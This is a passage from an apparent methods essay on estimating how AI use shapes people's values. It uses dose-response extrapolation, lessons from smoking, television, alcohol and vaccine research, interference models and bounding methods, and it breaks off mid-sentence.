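Studies of second-hand smoke also provide evidence about very low doses, in people who never took up smoking. An earlier meta-analysis put the relative risk of heart disease at 1.30 for never smokers exposed to second-hand smoke and 1.39 for people who smoked one cigarette a day. If never smokers had less heart disease because of better habits, adjusting for other risk factors should shrink the difference between them and smokers. But the studies that adjusted for these factors found a higher relative risk for men who smoked one cigarette a day (1.74) than the other studies did (1.36), though the two sets of studies covered different populations.

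I would put most of the miss down to the curve, which looks like the steep early rise of the previous section. One of the largest smoking studies, Cancer Prevention Study II, fitted such a curve to cardiovascular disease:

relative risk = 1 + 0.2685 × dose^0.273

The dose is measured in milligrams of inhaled particles, about 12 mg for each cigarette smoked per day. The formula gives a relative risk of 1.53 at one cigarette a day and 2.20 at twenty, so the first cigarette accounts for 44% of the excess risk at twenty. The curve could be fixed at 1 for zero dose because the data included people who had never smoked.

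Even here, the zero-exposure group includes people who were exposed. Some studies may have counted former smokers as never smokers, and dropping three such studies raises men's relative risk at one cigarette a day from 1.48 to 1.53. Many never smokers also breathed other people's smoke. Both problems raise the risk in the comparison group, which makes the extrapolated line's error look smaller than it is.

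### Television and the frightened non-viewer

Like AI researchers today, television researchers struggled to find people with zero exposure. By 1981, 98% of American homes had a set, and Swerdlow reported in *A Question of Impact* (1981) that researchers found it virtually impossible to form a control group. Most compared heavy viewers with light ones instead, even though the heaviest viewers tended to have less money and education.

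The best-known work of this kind is cultivation research, led by George Gerbner. According to *Violence Profile No. 11*, it grew out of a project that began in 1967–68. The theory predicts that the more television people watch, the more their picture of the world resembles the one on the screen. Gerbner's team counted what happened in programmes and then asked survey respondents questions with a "television answer". One question was whether your chance of being involved in violence in a given week is about 1 in 10 (the television answer) or about 1 in 100. According to Potter's *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), the team put that chance at 30% to 64% for television characters and a third of 1% for real Americans. Heavier viewers were more likely to give the television answer, but the correlations were typically below 0.15.

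The team's category of light viewers often included everyone who watched up to two hours a day, even people who watched nothing. In 1980 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same survey data with the non-viewers separated out. If the gradient continued down to zero, non-viewers should have been the least fearful group. Hirsch found that they were the most fearful, alienated and prone to anomie, a feeling that society has lost its norms. He also separated out people who watched eight or more hours a day, and they fitted the theory less well than other heavy viewers.

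Hirsch also complained that the boundaries between light and heavy viewing changed from one sample to the next. Gerbner's team replied in 1981 that the terms were only relative to a given sample. (Their separate argument that light viewers live in the same culture as heavy viewers concerns indirect influence.) Potter thinks the reply misses the point, since moving the boundaries can change the result when the relationship is curved. The reply also doesn't help with extrapolation, because ranking viewers from lighter to heavier doesn't show where zero viewing lies.

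Potter's own tests supported the suspicion that the relationship between viewing and belief isn't linear. Using data from pupils at one school, he sorted viewers into groups in four different ways. The relationship wasn't linear for any of his four measures. For three of them, the best predictor was 1 ÷ hours of viewing, though it explained little of the variation. This reciprocal is undefined at zero hours, so a researcher who wanted to include non-viewers would first have to add a constant to the hours, which would affect the results as arbitrarily as adding 1 before taking a logarithm.

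Hirsch's result doesn't establish that a little television calms people down, because the non-viewers may have been more fearful for other reasons. When about 95% of American households had a set, Time magazine described the remaining 5% as a mixture of people in mountain areas without reception, people who couldn't afford a set, people who looked down on television, and former addicts who had given it up. Poverty and isolation could each make someone fearful regardless of television. Non-viewers were also rare, so estimates about them are imprecise. If 2% of people watch nothing, a survey of 1,500 includes about 30 of them, and a percentage based on 30 people has a margin of error of up to 18 points.

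The check failed, and nobody could say why. Hirsch showed that the gradient among viewers poorly predicted what actual non-viewers were like, but this didn't establish what viewers would have been like without television. To find out, researchers would have needed something like the smoking studies' records of people who cut down or quit, or measurements from before the non-viewers' neighbours bought their sets.

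### Alcohol and the people who had quit

For decades, studies found that people who drank a little lived longer than people who drank nothing, while heavy drinkers died earliest. At face value, the dose-response curve is non-monotone, since the first drinks help and later ones harm.

Shaper, Wannamethee and Walker (1988) proposed a different explanation in *Alcohol and mortality in British men*. They followed 7,735 middle-aged men and argued that men tend to drink less, or stop, as their health gets worse. The non-drinkers therefore included men who were already ill. Illness had lowered these men's dose, but the curve treats the dose as the cause of the illness.

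Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?*, examined how much this mattered across 87 studies. Before correction, people who drank up to about 25 grams of alcohol a day, a little under two American standard drinks, had a 14% lower risk of dying than abstainers. Former drinkers had a 22% higher risk. After the researchers adjusted for how each study defined abstainers and for other aspects of study quality, the moderate drinkers' advantage shrank to 3%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

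A rough calculation shows that former drinkers could produce an effect of this size. Suppose lifelong abstainers have a risk of 1, former drinkers 1.22 and light drinkers 0.97. If half the people recorded at zero are former drinkers, that group averages 1.11. Light drinkers then appear to have a relative risk of 0.97 ÷ 1.11, or 0.87, and most of their apparent protection comes from including former drinkers in the comparison group.

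Removing the quitters doesn't make lifelong abstainers comparable to drinkers, though. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, used lifelong abstainers as the reference group across 107 studies. The relative risk was 0.93 for up to 24 grams a day and 1.05 for 25 to 44 grams, neither significantly different from 1. A straight line through the midpoints of those two groups predicts 0.86 at zero, but lifelong abstainers, as the reference group, are at 1. Both estimates are uncertain, so the gap may be partly due to chance. If it's real, either light drinking protects people or lifelong abstainers have other disadvantages, such as the poor health some have had since they were young.

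Genetic data can help tell these apart. Many people in East Asia carry variants that make drinking unpleasant, so they drink less for a reason that has little to do with their health or way of life. *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology* (Millwood, Walters et al., 2019) used these variants in a study of about 500,000 Chinese adults. As usual, men who reported moderate drinking had fewer strokes than men who reported none. But stroke risk rose steadily with the amount men's genes predicted they would drink, with no dip at low doses. Among women, very few of whom drank, the same variants made little difference to stroke risk, which suggests that the genes were acting through alcohol. For stroke, then, the people at zero were a misleading comparison group. I reached the opposite conclusion for smoking, and the hold-out check alone could not have distinguished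 the two cases.

### Who avoids AI now

People who avoid AI are not a random sample either. Parikh and colleagues use a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults in which 73% of those without a high school diploma said they rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. People over 60 and people in poorer households were also overrepresented among those who rarely or never use it.

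Age alone could make the check fail. Suppose AI has no effect on how much people care about personal success, but adults under 30 average 56 on the scale and those over 65 average 48. In a sample with equal numbers from each age group, and with the rates of chatbot non-use in Pew's 2026 survey (34% of the younger group and 77% of the older), non-users would average 50.5 and users 53.9. The gap of about 3.5 points would be entirely due to age.

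The researcher can address this example by comparing people of the same age, and can do the same for education and income. The attitudes that lead people to avoid AI, such as the distrust and privacy worries that Pew's non-users reported, are harder to adjust for. Someone who uses AI and someone of the same age and education who refuses to could differ a good deal in the values the survey is meant to measure.

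A "rarely or never" category also merges the zero group with the group next to it, which is the mistake the television researchers made. Merging "never" with "once or twice" in the survey by Perlis and colleagues would give a group in which a fifth had tried AI. If there is an any-use effect, that fifth already has it, so the combined average measures neither the outcome at zero exposure nor the effect of a very small dose.

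### Making non-users more usable

The same outcome measured before anybody used AI is by far the most useful data to have, because the researcher can then run the hold-out check twice. In the invented data, all three groups of users averaged 49 in the earlier survey, so a line through their earlier scores is flat and predicts 49 at zero exposure. If the people who still don't use AI averaged 44 in that survey, the line misses by 5 points. AI can't have caused that miss, because nobody was using it yet. Today's line also misses by 5 points, so the earlier difference accounts for the whole miss and leaves none to attribute to the line's shape.

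The same calculation can be done with changes over time rather than levels. The straight line puts users' average without AI at 50, a rise of 1 point since the earlier survey, and non-users also rose by 1 point, from 44 to 45. If non-users had started at 49 and fallen to 45, the whole 5-point gap between their average and the line's estimate would have appeared since AI arrived. That would be some support for an any-use jump, but only if users would have followed the same downward trend without AI. People who reject a technology that everyone around them is adopting may well be drifting away from the majority in other ways.

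Without an earlier survey, a researcher can try the check on something AI could not have changed, such as the subject people chose to study before chatbots existed. If non-users are far from the line on that too, they probably differ from users in ways that matter. A close match is less reassuring because the outcome may not be sensitive to the differences the researcher is worried about, just as lung cancer couldn't settle whether never smokers have healthier hearts.

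Surveys should ask non-users why they don't use AI and report scores separately for each reason. Suppose people who dislike what AI stands for have an average score of 43, those worried about privacy 45, and those who have never got round to using it 50. All three groups have zero exposure, so the curve can't explain why they differ. If all three averaged 45, it would be harder to attribute the non-users' average to one unusual type of person, although the groups might still share something that users lack.

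The closest equivalent to the alcohol studies' genetic variants is a barrier that keeps people away from AI for reasons unrelated to their values. An employer might block chatbots on work computers, or a service might not support someone's first language. People facing such a barrier may resemble users much more than refusers do. But barriers are rarely as arbitrary as genes. Lack of money and poor connections kept some families from having a television, and both can affect how people see the world. A firm that blocks chatbots may be a bank or a law office whose staff were already ambitious and can still use AI at home. Before relying on a barrier, the researcher should check that people on either side of it had similar scores before AI, and that the barrier kept people at zero exposure. People who would not have used AI anyway are the equivalent of the women in the Chinese study. If their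 scores differ depending on whether they face the barrier, it is affecting them by some route other than AI use.

As in the alcohol studies, quitters can distort the zero group, here by pushing its average up or down. People who gave up chatbots because they felt they were becoming too competitive would raise the average if some of that change has lasted, while people who quit because they never cared about competing would lower it. The researcher can run the check on never-users alone, then add the quitters to see how much the result changes.

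Non-users who later start using AI are also worth analyzing separately. Their scores from before they started reflect zero exposure, and their willingness to use AI makes them a closer match for today's users than people who never start. They are still late adopters, though, and may differ from those who signed up in the first year.

Sorting non-users this way shrinks the sample. Suppose 50 non-users remain after a researcher removes quitters, people who have tried AI once or twice, and everyone who avoids it on principle. With a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. That is too wide to tell whether the true value at zero exposure is 50, as on the straight line, or 46, as on the curve with a steep early rise.

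## How indirect influence changes the gradient and the zero point

The curves and checks so far assume that a person's score depends only on their own hours of AI use. Vaccination shows how this assumption can fail. Unvaccinated people are less likely to catch cholera if their neighbours are vaccinated, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same village misses the protection they share. Statisticians call it interference when one person's exposure affects another person's outcome. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces the idea to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished events whose frequency depends on how many people are affected from events whose frequency doesn't.

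With interference, a person's potential score depends on two quantities. Write it as Y(d, e), where d is the person's own hours and e is the indirect influence that reaches them through other people. Then

own-abstention effect = Y(d, e) − Y(0, e)

whole-society effect = Y(d, e) − Y(0, 0)

The two effects differ by Y(0, e) − Y(0, 0), what someone who never used AI would still pick up from everybody else. How indirect influence changes the gradient depends on who receives it and how it combines with their own use.

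### Equal influence on everybody

Suppose that other people's use affects everybody equally:

score = 44 + 0.5 × own hours + 1 × average hours in the population

Average use is 6 hours, so the formula gives the same 51, 53 and 55 as before. Everybody gets 6 points from other people's use, the slope is still half a point per hour, and the straight line still reaches 50 at zero. That is the right score if only one person had never used AI, because one person barely changes the population's average. If nobody had used AI, the average would be zero hours and everybody would score 44. The effect on a 10-hour user is therefore 5 points compared with a world where only that person had never used AI, or 11 points compared with one where nobody had.

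The survey can't measure those 6 points, even if it includes non-users. The non-users would average 50, exactly as the line predicts, so the line would pass the hold-out check and still be 6 points too high for a society without AI.

Difference-in-differences doesn't recover the indirect influence either, because it subtracts any change that all groups share. Everyone averaged 49 in the survey taken before AI, and a person who abstained while others used AI would score 50 now. That 1-point rise could be 6 points of indirect influence minus a 5-point fall for unrelated reasons.

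### Saturation

Now suppose that people would score 40 without any AI, and that indirect influence works like extra hours of their own use. If x is the total of the two, AI adds

20x ÷ (4 + x)

points. The first 4 units add 10 points, and no amount adds more than 20.

| Own hours | Score with no indirect influence | Score with 6 units from contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 52 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
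| 6 | 52 | 55 |
| 10 | 54.3 | 56 |

AI has changed everyone more in the right-hand column, but the gap between the 2-hour and 10-hour groups shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.7.

Indirect influence makes extrapolation to a lone abstainer more accurate. Without it, a straight line through the 2-hour and 10-hour groups reaches 44.8 at zero, nearly 5 points too high. With it, the line reaches 52.7, only 0.7 points above the 52 a lone abstainer would score. The error shrinks because people's contacts have already moved everyone past the steepest part of the curve, and the rest is nearly straight. Crump and colleagues make a similar argument about background exposure. But the same line is now 12.7 points too high for a society without AI.

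The gradient flattens here because each extra unit of exposure does less than the one before. With a threshold, the gradient can steepen instead. Suppose AI has no effect until total exposure reaches 8 units, after which each unit adds half a point. Without indirect influence, people at 10 hours score 1 point more than people at 2. If everybody gets 6 units from contacts, the gap is 4 points, because every hour beyond the second now adds half a point.

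### Averaging with contacts

People also adjust their views toward those of their friends. Suppose that a person's own AI use would bring them to 50 + 0.5 × hours, but that they give this view a weight of 0.6 and the average view of their contacts a weight of 0.4. If everybody's contacts are a random mix of the three groups, those contacts average 53, and

score = 0.6 × (50 + 0.5 × own hours) + 0.4 × 53 = 51.2 + 0.3 × own hours

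The slope has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, and the score at zero has risen from 50 to 51.2. A lone abstainer would indeed score 51.2, because their AI-using friends would raise their score, but if nobody used AI, everybody would score 50.

Random errors in recorded hours, when 60% of the variance was real, produced exactly the same line as conversation did. If errors flattened the line, dividing the slope by 0.6 gives the true effect of a person's own use. If conversation flattened it, the slope of 0.3 is already correct for one person who abstains while others keep using AI, and 10 hours of use would have added 3 points for that person. Dividing those 3 points by 0.6 would instead give the difference between a society where everybody uses AI for 10 hours and one where nobody uses it. Measuring the same people's hours twice can reveal random errors but not the influence of friends.

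Averaging spreads AI's influence across the population without adding to it. The mean is 53 with or without the conversations, so the average whole-society effect stays at 3 points, but the average own-abstention effect falls from 3 points to 1.8.

### Sorted contacts

Contacts are rarely a random mix. Suppose that each person's score depends on how much their own contacts use AI:

score = 44 + 0.5 × own hours + 1 × contacts' average hours

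If heavy users tend to know heavy users, the contacts of a 10-hour user might average 7.2 hours and those of a 2-hour user 4.8. The three groups then score 49.8, 53 and 56.2, and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The slope rises this much even if the lightest and heaviest users have only about 48% of their contacts in their own group, with 33% in the middle group and 18% in the group at the other end.

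If light users tend to know heavy users instead, which swaps the two averages, the groups score 52.2, 53 and 53.8, and the slope falls to 0.2. This might happen in couples where one partner consults the chatbot for both, or in offices where everyone takes their questions to the same heavy user.

In both cases, a 10-hour user's own hours add 5 points. The straight line gives 8 points in the first case and 2 in the second, because it also includes a difference that comes from the person's friends. The first pattern is probably more common, since AI use varies with age and education, and people tend to have friends of similar age and education. Sorting by itself would then make the gradient among users too steep.

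### When the gradient flattens

A comparison between people an hour apart involves a difference in their own use and often a difference in their contacts' use as well:

gradient = effect of one more hour of own use + (effect of one more hour of contacts' use × difference in contacts' hours per hour of own use)

When heavy users know heavy users, this is 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8.

Indirect influence therefore flattens the gradient if it reaches light users more strongly than heavy ones, or if it makes people's own hours of AI use matter less, either because they have already heard much of what AI would tell them or because friends pull one another's views closer together. The gradient doesn't change if indirect influence adds the same amount to everybody's score. It gets steeper if heavy users receive more of that influence, or if the influence lifts people to a threshold.

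The table applies each model to someone who uses AI for 10 hours a week.

| Model | Slope among users | Line at zero | Had this person alone never used AI | Had nobody used AI | Own-abstention effect | Whole-society effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 5 | 11 |
| Saturation | 0.33 | 52.7 | 52 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Averaging | 0.3 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 50 | 3 | 4.2 |
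| Heavy users know heavy users | 0.8 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 44 | 5 | 12.2 |
| Light users know heavy users | 0.2 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 44 | 5 | 9.8 |

The slope is very weak evidence about the size of the whole-society effect. Saturation and averaging produce almost the same slope, but the whole-society effect is 16 points with saturation and 4.2 with averaging. In all five rows, indirect influence is also assumed to push people in the same direction as their own use. If people instead react against friends who constantly talk about their chatbots, the whole-society effect could be smaller than the own-abstention effect.

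### The shared-culture argument

Television researchers used indirect influence to explain why their correlations were so small. Gerbner and colleagues, in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), report that hundreds of cultivation studies typically found a correlation of about 0.10 between viewing and beliefs, so viewing accounted for about 1% of the variation. They expected modest differences because even light viewers may watch several hours a day and "live in the same general culture as heavy viewers". A large effect on society might therefore produce only small differences between light and heavy viewers. They also point out that a change of a few degrees in average temperature is enough to cause an ice age.

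This combines two arguments. The first is that if light viewers watch several hours a day, the lowest dose is far from zero, so comparing them with heavy viewers can miss most of the effect even if people don't influence each other. (In one of the chapter's own analyses, though, light viewers watched an hour a day or less.) The second argument, about shared culture, concerns indirect influence. It gives a good reason to think that the whole-society effect is larger than the gradient suggests, but it explains why the gradient is small only under conditions like saturation or averaging. If indirect influence affects everyone equally and simply adds to the direct effect, light and heavy viewers would differ by as much as they would without it.

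A more serious objection is that researchers can use the argument to explain away any null result. Gerbner and colleagues used a "Mean World Index" to measure how far people saw others as selfish and untrustworthy. Among Americans with some college education, 28% of light viewers and 43% of heavy viewers scored high. Among those with no college education, 53% of both light and heavy viewers did. They interpret this as "mainstreaming", in which heavy viewing makes the views of people from different backgrounds more alike. A sceptic could say that television had no effect on the less educated group. The comparison is a weak test if the theory counts both a gradient in one group and its absence in another as support. Someone who found no gradient anywhere could still claim that television had already influenced everybody, although a shared culture wouldn't explain why Hirsch's non-viewers were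 the most fearful.

Researchers can test the argument if they commit in advance to a model that predicts where the gradient should be steep. Under the saturation model, the gap between 2-hour and 10-hour users is 7.6 points if their contacts contribute nothing, 4.2 if contacts contribute 3 units and 2.7 if they contribute 6. The gradient should therefore be steeper in communities where few people use AI, and among people whose friends rarely use it. If AI has no effect, there should be no gradient in those groups either. If indirect influence is equal and additive, the gradient should be the same everywhere, but non-users should score higher where more of their neighbours use AI.

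Gerbner and colleagues regard comparisons between countries as the best test of system-wide differences. But the foreign studies they describe mostly compare heavy and light viewers within one country, which brings back the original problem. One study in England found little support for the theory's claims about violence. Gerbner and colleagues note that British programmes contained little violence and that American programmes filled only about 15% of screen time. That explanation is reasonable, and the study would have been a strong test if someone had used the explanation to predict the result beforehand.

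### Does AI influence pass between people?

AI can change a non-user's values through a friend who uses it only if it changes the friend, the friend speaks or acts differently as a result, and this changes the non-user's values. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, mostly with outcomes other than values.

Words that AI writing tends to overuse, such as "delve" and "surpass", have become more common in speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared unscripted conversation from before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Use of 20 such words rose by about 23% on average, while use of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

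The speakers had no script, so the change isn't just due to people reading out text that a chatbot wrote. But six of the 20 words became less common, and only five rose significantly when tested individually. One of the five was "align", which may have risen because technology podcasts started discussing AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. If it did, the speakers may have picked up the words from their own chatbots rather than from other people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, treat such findings as evidence that AI is already influencing human expression, but they caution that adopting AI's vocabulary differs from letting it make decisions. It also differs greatly from adopting AI's view of success.

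Experiments give better evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can affect how someone treats the next person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people to discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. They randomly varied whether the chatbot always agreed, always disagreed or gave both sides. In the human conversation, participants expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges if their chatbot had agreed with them, 39% if it had given both sides and 31% if it had disagreed.

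The human partner was a research assistant following a script, so the experiment can't show whether the partner's opinion would have changed. It also had no group without the chatbot. With only about six usable exchanges per participant, the percentages are less precise than the total of 502 exchanges might suggest.

People may also carry their behaviour toward a chatbot over to other people. In an experiment reported in *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants wrote an email to a subordinate who had made a mistake. Those who had earlier blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion in their emails than those who had praised it. The scenario was imaginary, and participants apparently carried over their own tone rather than anything ChatGPT had written.

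*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave some patients a health chatbot. If those patients had changed how their doctors practised, the doctors' other patients should have been affected too. The other patients' outcomes suggested that there was little such influence and that the chatbot worked mainly through the patients who used it. This route, from one patient through a doctor to another, is narrow, and friends who talk every day may influence each other more.

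The clearest demonstration of the whole chain comes from *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), in which the researchers paid 1,155 people to find high-scoring routes through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach larger rewards later. In human-only groups, one participant in 600 discovered it unaided.

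The researchers also set up 15 populations whose first generation included three machine players that had learned the strategy. Players in each later generation could watch a player from the generation before. In 9 of the 15 populations, human players were still learning the strategy in the last generation, when they had only other people to learn from.

Values might spread less easily, because they aren't scored. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, participants could see each potential teacher's score, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. In their computer simulation, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared if learners copied somebody at random instead of the best performer.

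*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports 50,000 simulated group discussions in which language models played both the people and the AI. An AI instructed to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.07 points on a five-point scale in networks of varied people, and by 0.12 in groups of similar people. If humans behaved this way, the size of AI's influence would depend on who talks to whom. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for future research.

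Such simulations may exaggerate how easily influence spreads. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choices that researchers had earlier given to people. In choices between energy policies, other people's support had a relative importance of 13% for humans, 51% for GPT-3.5, 30% for Claude and 24% for DeepSeek. For a small GPT-5 model it was 12%, though by another measure that model was also more susceptible to social influence than humans. Feng and colleagues didn't test the models that Grisold and Schneider used.

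These studies show that AI can affect how its users talk to others, and that people can pass on a useful strategy that a machine discovered. None of them measured whether the values of people who don't use AI change when their friends start using it. The figures in the five models, such as 1 point for each hour of contacts' use, are therefore assumptions. Replacing them with estimates requires data on other people's AI use.

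### Contacts' use as a second dose

The simplest approach is to record each person's own AI use and that of the people around them as two separate doses. Vaccine researchers have done this with data from a 1985 cholera trial in Bangladesh. In *The Role of Vaccine Coverage within Social Networks in Cholera Vaccine Efficacy*, Root, Giebultowicz and colleagues (2011) used records of people moving between households, usually for marriage, to identify groups of households with family ties. They then calculated the share of each participant's network that had received the vaccine.

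Among people who received a placebo, 5.28 per 1,000 caught cholera in the fifth of networks with the lowest vaccine coverage, compared with 3.27 in the fifth with the highest. The difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people was still statistically significant in every fifth except the one with the lowest coverage. Unvaccinated people can therefore benefit from others' vaccination without the difference between the two groups disappearing.

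The result also depended on the definition of a contact. When Root and colleagues linked single households instead of the larger clusters in which related families live, the trend among placebo recipients was no longer significant. Ali, Kim and colleagues (2018) used distance instead of family ties in *Herd protection of unvaccinated adults by oral cholera vaccines in rural Bangladesh*, and found that an unvaccinated adult's risk fell by 14% for each 10% rise in coverage among people living within 500 metres. For AI, the relevant contacts might be members of a household, a work team or a group chat, which has no location.

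An AI survey could ask about the five people a respondent talks to most, or preferably survey those people directly. The researcher would then fit

score = a + b × own hours + c × contacts' average hours

When heavy users tend to know other heavy users, a regression on own hours alone gives a slope of 0.8. Adding contacts' hours recovers the true effects, 0.5 for own hours (b) and 1 for contacts' hours (c). This works only if contacts' average hours vary among people with the same hours of their own. If every 10-hour user's contacts averaged exactly 7.2 hours, and the average was likewise fixed at every other level of use, we couldn't separate the two effects.

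A harder problem is that people choose their friends. If ambitious people befriend each other and all take up AI early, c will be positive even if they don't influence each other. Measuring everyone's values before they used AI would help, as would studying contacts people didn't choose, such as randomly assigned roommates. Respondents may also guess at their friends' hours of AI use, and random errors in those guesses shrink c. If heavy users tend to befriend each other, some of the friends' influence then shows up in b, as though it came from the person's own use.

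### Randomising communities, then people

Two-stage randomisation avoids the problem that people choose their friends. Researchers randomly assign each community a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in the community receives the treatment. Suppose that half the people in town A use AI for 10 hours a week and the rest don't use it, so average use is 5 hours. Nobody in town B uses it. Under the equal-influence model, town A's users score 54 and its non-users 49, while everybody in town B scores 44. In Halloran's terms for vaccines, the difference from town B is the indirect effect for town A's non-users, the total effect for its users, and the overall effect for the town as a whole.

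| Comparison | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in town A | 54 − 49 | 5 |
| Non-users in A and people in B (indirect) | 49 − 44 | 5 |
| Users in A and people in B (total) | 54 − 44 | 10 |
| Everybody in A and everybody in B (overall) | 51.5 − 44 | 7.5 |

An experiment within town A would detect only the first of these effects. A real study would need many towns, because any two towns also differ in other ways.

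According to *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Philipson suggested experiments of this kind in 2000. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists later uses in studies of cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans. A Honduran trial on maternal and child health, described in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, is an example closer to values. Its researchers randomly assigned each village a dosage and then chose households within it. They expected people's participation to affect their neighbours, since the programme was partly meant to address community norms.

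The first stage isn't always strictly necessary. The 2017 paper shows that researchers can identify the influence of others as long as every combination of treated and untreated people has some chance of occurring. But if a researcher tosses a coin for each person in communities of 100, nearly all the communities will have between 40% and 60% of people treated. Assigning communities treated shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gives a much wider spread.

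Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, show that the better a design measures the influence of other people, the less power it has to detect the average effect of treatment. A researcher can instead test more limited claims about that influence. Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, provide tests of whether other people's treatment has no effect on any untreated person, or none larger than a stated limit, and of whether untreated people's outcomes never fall as the treated share rises.

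These designs usually assume that people influence each other within communities but not between them. That is more plausible for villages in Honduras than for AI users, who share the same internet. If AI's influence spreads from town A to town B, the difference between the towns will be smaller than AI's true effect. A researcher could raise the share of users in some workplaces or schools by offering free accounts, but would struggle to find or create a real version of town B, where nobody uses AI.

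### Extrapolating to a society with no users

Estimating the whole-society effect therefore takes a second extrapolation, from the lowest share of users in any community down to zero. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) analyses a similar problem for companies that introduce a new feature gradually. Let F(p) be the average outcome when a randomly chosen share p of the population has the feature. The full effect is F(1) − F(0). A company such as LinkedIn can measure F(0) before the launch, measure the average again at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and extrapolate to F(1). It doesn't need to know who is connected to whom. Researchers studying AI and values have to extrapolate down to F(0) instead, because they have data at high shares and none at zero.

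Suppose that three otherwise similar communities have 60%, 80% and 100% users, that users average 6 hours a week in each, and that influence is equal and additive. The communities average 49.4, 51.2 and 53 points. A straight line through these averages reaches 44 at zero users, so the average whole-society effect where everybody uses AI is 9 points. If people instead pick up influence from others only once 40% of their community uses AI, perhaps because it takes that many to change what people consider normal, the three averages stay the same. But a community with no users would then average 46.4, and the effect would be 6.6 points. This is the same threshold problem as before, with the share of users as the dose.

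Cortez and colleagues choose a shape for the curve by limiting how people's influences combine. If each contact's use adds a fixed amount regardless of what other contacts do, F is a straight line. If pairs of contacts have a joint effect, for instance because a second friend's AI-inspired advice confirms the first's, F can contain a squared term. If groups of up to β people have a joint effect, F is a polynomial of degree at most β. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) notes that β + 1 different shares are enough to determine it. But low-degree polynomials generally don't fit thresholds or saturation. Someone who changes their mind only when most of their 20 friends have done so could require a degree of about 20, and therefore data from about 21 different shares.

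Even one bend makes the estimate fragile. A quadratic curve through the three communities puts the average at zero at

F(0) = 10 × F(60%) − 15 × F(80%) + 6 × F(100%)

An error of 0.2 points in the middle community's average would move the quadratic's value at zero by 3 points. If each of the three averages has a standard error of 0.5 points, the standard error of the value at zero is about 1.4 points for the straight line and about 9.5 for the quadratic. The estimate at zero is therefore precise enough to be useful only if the researcher assumes that F is straight.

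Surveys from 2021 describe a society without chatbots, but they don't show what people today would be like without AI, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether there is still a human baseline that AI has not influenced. Old surveys can at least show whether an extrapolated zero is plausible. The invented population averaged 49 before anybody used AI, so an extrapolated value of 44 today implies that scores would have fallen by 5 points without it. If the average had stayed close to 49 for the previous twenty years, a fall that large would need a cause. A researcher who couldn't find one should suspect that the model overestimates the effect of other people's AI use.

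## Bounding the answer, adding evidence near zero and reporting it

After checking the curve against non-users and allowing for indirect influence, a researcher may still have several curves that fit the data and no good reason to prefer one. The researcher can then state an assumption that seems defensible, such as "using AI more never lowers the score", and report the range of effects it permits.

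### Manski's bounds

*Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) shows what such restrictions achieve when researchers assume nothing about why people take the doses they do. Each person provides one data point, their actual dose and outcome. Manski's method finds every response curve that passes through that point and satisfies the restriction, then averages the extremes across people.

Monotone response assumes that a person's score never falls as their dose rises. Someone who scores 55 at 10 hours a week would then score at most 55 at zero hours, and at least 0 because that is the lowest possible score. So the average score at zero hours in the invented survey lies between 0 and 53, and the average effect of AI is also between 0 and 53 points.

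Concave-monotone response also assumes diminishing returns, so each further hour adds no more than the one before. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, illustrate the resulting lower bound with a line from a person's observed dose and outcome to an outcome of zero at zero dose. A concave curve can't fall below that line between those two points, so someone who scores 55 at 10 hours would score at least 11 at 2 hours. At zero hours the line gives 0, which the researcher already knew, so the restriction doesn't narrow the range there.

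Okumura and Usui also assume that, at any given dose, people who chose more of the treatment would on average do at least as well as people who chose less. For AI, this would mean that ambitious people use it more. Going from 2 hours to 10 then adds between 0 and 4 points, where 4 is the difference between the 2-hour and 10-hour groups. In Okumura and Usui's data on schooling and wages, combining all these assumptions cut the upper limits to between 39% and 80% of what they were without assuming diminishing returns. But the total effect of AI could still be anything from 0 to 53 points.

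To get a useful range, the researcher has to assume that the group means of 51, 53 and 55 are three points on one average causal dose-response curve. That is a strong assumption without random assignment. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared standard non-experimental estimates with its own experimental results and found that the non-experimental ones were biased in unpredictable directions.

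### Four ranges for 10 hours

If the means are causal, going from 2 hours to 10 adds 4 points. Let g be the number of points that the first two hours add. Then

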